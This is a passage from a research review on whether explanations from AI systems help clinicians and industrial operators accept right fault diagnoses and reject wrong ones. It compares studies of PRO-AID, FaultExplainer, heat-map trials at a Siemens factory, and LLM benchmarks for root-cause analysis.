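| Sources | +2 | −6 | 13 to 23 seconds per question |
| Slower designs | about −5 | −16 | 30 seconds for the enforced wait |
| Reminder to verify (logic questions) | +5 | −12 | Little |
| Highlighted uncertainty (logic questions) | −14 | −18 | Moderate |
| Implicit answer (logic questions) | −8 | −19 | Considerable |

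All five changes reduced acceptance of wrong predictions more than acceptance of right ones, but for highlighting the difference was only 4 points. These figures come from different tasks, so they can't show which change is best. The two-sided explanations tested by Palod and colleagues are also promising because, like sources, they can give the reader evidence against the prediction.

None of the results in the table comes from experts. Clinicians may gain less from general warnings, since wrong advice harmed even physicians with AI training in the earlier trial in Pakistan. In the skin-image experiments by Xu and colleagues, deciding before seeing the AI's answer did not detectably change physicians' final accuracy. Links to the patient's record seem more likely to help, because even an expert has to look up a laboratory value.

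Even short checks can take hours across many patients. If sources had the same effect on clinicians as on Kim and colleagues' participants, and a model was wrong about 100 of 1,000 patients, the clinicians would spend about four extra hours and accept six fewer wrong predictions. That is roughly 40 minutes for each error avoided. A signal that flagged doubtful predictions could reduce this time by letting clinicians check only those, but they would miss any wrong prediction that it marked as safe.

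## Does the evidence carry over to operators of industrial systems?

The medical evidence probably carries over only in part. Like clinicians, operators of industrial systems are likely to follow wrong diagnoses, but they can often check them in ways that clinicians can't. No published experiment seems to have tested whether written explanations help plant operators or on-call engineers accept right diagnoses and reject wrong ones. The closest controlled test used heat maps, which helped factory workers, but not radiologists, catch a model's errors. The evidence on written explanations consists mostly of demonstrations and ratings.

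### How an operator can check a diagnosis

Sensors in a plant report continuously, and engineers who know its layout can write equations for how it should behave. Doctors don't have such complete data or equations for a patient. An operator can also often confirm a diagnosis by replacing a part and seeing whether the alarm stops. But a wrong repair wastes time, and the fault may spread while it is being done. Automatic controllers make faults harder to trace because they adjust valves and flows to compensate, so the most obvious change may be far from the cause.

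In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) studied this kind of checking in a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something fails, an automated aid names the fault without giving reasons. Before sending a repair order, the operator can verify most diagnoses by clicking open two to four readings. The repair takes 60 seconds, and the warning light turns green only if the order was right.

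Many people skipped even this easy check. Manzey and colleagues describe earlier experiments with similar tasks in which between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, generally without opening all the readings they needed. The tendency was stronger among those who had never seen the aid fail, for example in training.

### PRO-AID: physics finds the fault and a language model explains it

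Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024), in *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, describe a system from Argonne National Laboratory in which a physics-based tool, PRO-AID, diagnoses the fault and GPT-4 only has to explain the result. The intended users include operators of nuclear power plants, but the demonstration used a liquid-sodium test loop.

Part of this loop is a heat exchanger, in which hot sodium warms cooler sodium flowing the other way. If both flows are equal and no heat escapes, the hot side should cool by as much as the cold side warms. The mismatch between the two is a *residual*:

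residual = (hot inlet − hot outlet) − (cold outlet − cold inlet)

Suppose the hot side cools from 300 °C to 200 °C and the cold side warms from 150 °C to 250 °C. The residual is 100 − 100 = 0. If the sensor at the hot outlet reads 10 °C too high, the residual becomes 90 − 100 = −10, although the sodium's temperature hasn't changed.

One residual can't show which of the four sensors is wrong, so PRO-AID calculates several from different combinations of sensors. In some of them it replaces a sensor with a value calculated from other measurements. The whole process has five steps:

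1. PRO-AID calculates the residuals from live readings.
2. A statistical test identifies residuals that differ from zero by more than measurement noise would explain.
3. PRO-AID compares the pattern of non-zero residuals with the pattern that each known fault would produce.
4. Another program gives GPT-4 the diagnosis, the residuals, the connections between sensors and components, and summaries of the sensor data.
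5. GPT-4 explains the diagnosis and answers the operator's questions.

In the demonstration, staff added 10 °C to the output of one temperature sensor, TC 117. About a minute later, five residuals became non-zero, in a pattern that matched a fault in TC 117. GPT-4 named this fault and listed the sensors behind each residual:

| Residual | TC 114 | TC 116 | TC 117 | TC 119 | Flow meter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
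| R1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| R2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| R3 | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| R5 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| R6 | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |

An operator can use this list to test the diagnosis. TC 114, TC 116 and TC 119 are each missing from one residual, so a fault in any one of them would not explain all five. TC 117 contributes to all five, but so does the flow meter. To rule out the flow meter, the operator would need to know that a residual that depends on the flow meter but not on TC 117 had stayed at zero. GPT-4's explanation didn't list the residuals that stayed at zero. When the researchers asked about the other possible faults, GPT-4 wrote only that each would have triggered a different set of residuals. Like the explanation for pancreatitis, this one gave evidence for the diagnosis but not against the closest alternative.

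Limiting GPT-4's role also didn't ensure that its reasons supported its conclusions. It wrote that readings from TC 119, a working sensor, were becoming less consistent, and then concluded that the sensor was operating normally. PRO-AID can recognise only the faults it has a pattern for, so if another fault produced the same pattern, GPT-4 could clearly explain a wrong match. The demonstration covered a single fault, and Dave and colleagues did not test whether the explanations helped operators.

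### FaultExplainer: the language model looks for the cause

*FaultExplainer* (Khan, Nahar and colleagues, 2024) gives the language model much more freedom. The system monitors the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant with 53 variables. A statistical method learns how the variables normally move together and raises an alarm when they depart from that pattern. The system then gives a language model a description of the plant and the six variables that contributed most to the alarm, and the model suggests causes.

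The researchers gave GPT-4o and o1-preview a list of 15 possible causes and asked each model for the three most likely. Eleven of the faults triggered an alarm. GPT-4o included the right cause, or one that the six variables could not distinguish from it, for seven of these faults, and o1-preview for nine. If only the first suggestion counts, the figures fall to four and five respectively. GPT-4o also suggested the loss of one raw material, feed A, for all 11 faults, so an operator would have learned nothing from seeing that cause on the list.

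In one case, the fault was random variation in the temperature of a raw material, feed C. Among the six selected variables, the flow of feed A had risen by 44% and the flow of steam to a purification unit by 10%. o1-preview's explanation was that the chemical reaction had gradually slowed, perhaps because of an ageing catalyst, and that the controllers had added more feed A to maintain production and more steam to remove unreacted material. Like its correct explanation of a different fault, this one included the claim that the proposed cause explained all six changes. An operator who checked the six changes would have found them all in the data. To find evidence against the explanation, the operator would have had to search the other 47 variables.

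In *Toward Trustworthy Diagnostic Reasoning for AI-Based Fault Diagnosis in Safety-Critical Systems*, a paper for the PSAM conference on risk assessment, Li and Groth (2026) require more than the right fault. The reasoning should distinguish the root cause from its symptoms and trace a physically plausible path by which the fault spread. The explanation should also be faithful to the model, physically meaningful and relevant to the operator's decision. These requirements are sensible, but the catalyst theory includes a root cause and a chemically plausible path and is still wrong. Li and Groth acknowledge that an explanation can be plausible without being valid, and suggest using engineering knowledge to constrain the reasoning. Their paper contains no experiment. PRO-AID's residuals come closer to a practical test, because a wrong cause will usually imply the wrong pattern of residuals.

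*When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) provides better evidence for leaving the diagnosis to a specialised tool. Seven recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, diagnosed 150 runs of the Tennessee Eastman simulation. They were right 64.7% of the time alone and 77.4% when they also saw the prediction of a simple statistical tool, but the tool alone was right 83.3% of the time. The models changed their answers too rarely. In 140 of the 295 cases where a model was wrong at first and the tool was right, the model still didn't give the right answer after seeing the tool's prediction. Kim didn't test whether a model that only explains the tool's prediction would help an operator judge it.

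### What the ratings measure

In *Natural Language Interpretability for ML-Based QoT Estimation via Large Language Models*, Ayoub, Natalino and colleagues (2025) asked experts to rate explanations of a model's predictions about optical networks. The model predicted the error rate of a planned connection rather than diagnosing a fault. A standard method calculated how much each feature of the connection had raised or lowered the prediction, and ChatGPT turned these numbers into prose. In a second version, ChatGPT also criticised and revised its own text.

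| | Direct prompt | With self-criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 61.8% | 65.2% |
| Covers the important factors (correct explanations only) | 96.8% | 98.9% |
| Usefulness out of 5 (correct explanations only) | 3.81 | 3.92 |

More than a third of the explanations were therefore wrong, and the high scores for scope and usefulness exclude them. An explanation counted as correct if it matched the numbers behind the prediction, so the ratings don't measure whether the explanations helped anyone recognise a wrong prediction.

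In the paper's example, ChatGPT wrongly wrote that a higher modulation order, which packs more data into each signal, leads to a lower predicted error rate. The numbers showed only that this connection's modulation order had lowered the prediction compared with the average. A network engineer could catch the mistake, because denser signals are normally more prone to errors.

The reasoning for a wrong diagnosis can look good, as ratings from the railway industry show. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Root Cause Analysis in Train Control Software*, Hermawan, Bucaioni and colleagues gave seven models 15 logs of failed software tests from the train maker Alstom and had them choose among five causes. On average, the models were right 32% of the time, but their reasoning scored 74% of the maximum.

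The most extreme result came from OpenAI's o3-mini, which got one of 15 logs right but scored 3.93 out of 5 for reasoning. Even if its right answer earned a 5, its 14 wrong answers averaged at least about 3.85. The researchers gave a 3 or more to reasoning in line with that of Alstom's experts. As in the medical reviews, a high reasoning score was a poor sign that the answer was right.

### Controlled tests in factories and software

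Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues ran nearly the same experiment in industry and medicine (*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, 2024). At a Siemens factory, 48 workers inspected 200 images of circuit boards for defects. In the United States, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw a score from an AI system, and half also saw a heat map of the suspicious area. The last column is a rough d′ calculated from the group averages.

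| Group | Right predictions followed | Wrong predictions overruled | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, score only | 93.5% | 86.4% | 2.6 |
| Workers, score and heat map | 98.6% | 96.9% | 4.1 |
| Radiologists, score only | 72.4% | 57.7% | 0.8 |
| Radiologists, score and heat map | 82.1% | 50.8% | 0.9 |

With heat maps, the workers became much better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. The radiologists mainly became more willing to accept predictions, as participants did in many of the medical experiments with text explanations.

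The most likely reason is that the workers had an easier way to check. They saw a picture of a faultless board beside each image, so they could compare the highlighted component with an intact one. The radiologists had no picture of the same patient's healthy chest to compare with. On the factory task, the heat maps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points for the workers and 6.3 for lay people, which suggests that the check needed little expertise.

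However, the system's accuracy implies that it was wrong about only five of the 200 boards. The improvement in catching errors was about half a board per worker, and it might not hold for other defects. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023), highlighting suspected faults helped when the AI system was right but not when it was wrong. Inspecting a product for visible defects is also much simpler than finding out why a plant is failing.

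The few experiments with written explanations come from software or measure only opinions. In *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging* (2023), people judged whether automatically generated software fixes were correct, which is close to accepting or rejecting a diagnosis. The researchers concluded that explanations could improve these judgements. In *Beyond the Traceback* (2026), programmers found error messages rewritten by a language model more readable, but did not fix significantly more bugs or fix them faster. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel added text by GPT-5.6 Sol to charts that explained predictions. Trust rose by 0.26 points on a five-point scale, but the researchers didn't measure whether the extra trust was deserved.

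On-call engineers, who repair failed cloud services, already use such explanations. *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (2023) describes a system that predicts the type of cause and explains it, and a team at Microsoft used its prediction component for several months. This shows that engineers were willing to use it, but not that they could tell when it was wrong. *PACE-LM* (2023) gives an example in which GPT-4's suggested cause would have led engineers away from the real problem, and proposes a confidence score to help them decide whether to follow a suggestion.

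### Which medical findings should transfer?

Operators should also tend to accept a wrong diagnosis when its supporting details are accurate, because nothing about this tendency is specific to medicine. The catalyst theory resembles the chest X-ray explanations that described an image accurately but supported the wrong finding. Operators will probably also skip checks that don't seem worth the effort, since participants in the capsule simulations often did so even when a check took only a few clicks.

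Explanations have a poor record of helping clinicians catch errors, but this may have more to do with medicine than with explanations. Clinicians often have no quick test that would settle whether a diagnosis is right, whereas in a plant an explanation could point to one. For example, it could tell the operator that if temperature sensor TC 117 is faulty, a replacement should read 10 °C lower. Such a test is useful only if it would give a different result under another diagnosis. In *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* (2026), language models diagnosing a simulated appliance spent about half of their turns on tests meant only to confirm a suspected fault.

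Expertise may protect operators from wrong explanations no better than it protects clinicians. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), people who had worked with air-handling units and chillers correctly answered only 43.8% and 41.7% of questions about faults in these machines, respectively. They might struggle to recognise a wrong explanation without a test to check it.

A direct experiment would be easier to run in industry than in medicine. In *Managing the unexpected* (2025), 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant in four groups with different kinds of support. Researchers could give two such groups the same correct and incorrect diagnoses but give only one group written reasons for them. The simulator could record which readings each person opened before deciding, which would show whether the reasons led people to check more or less.
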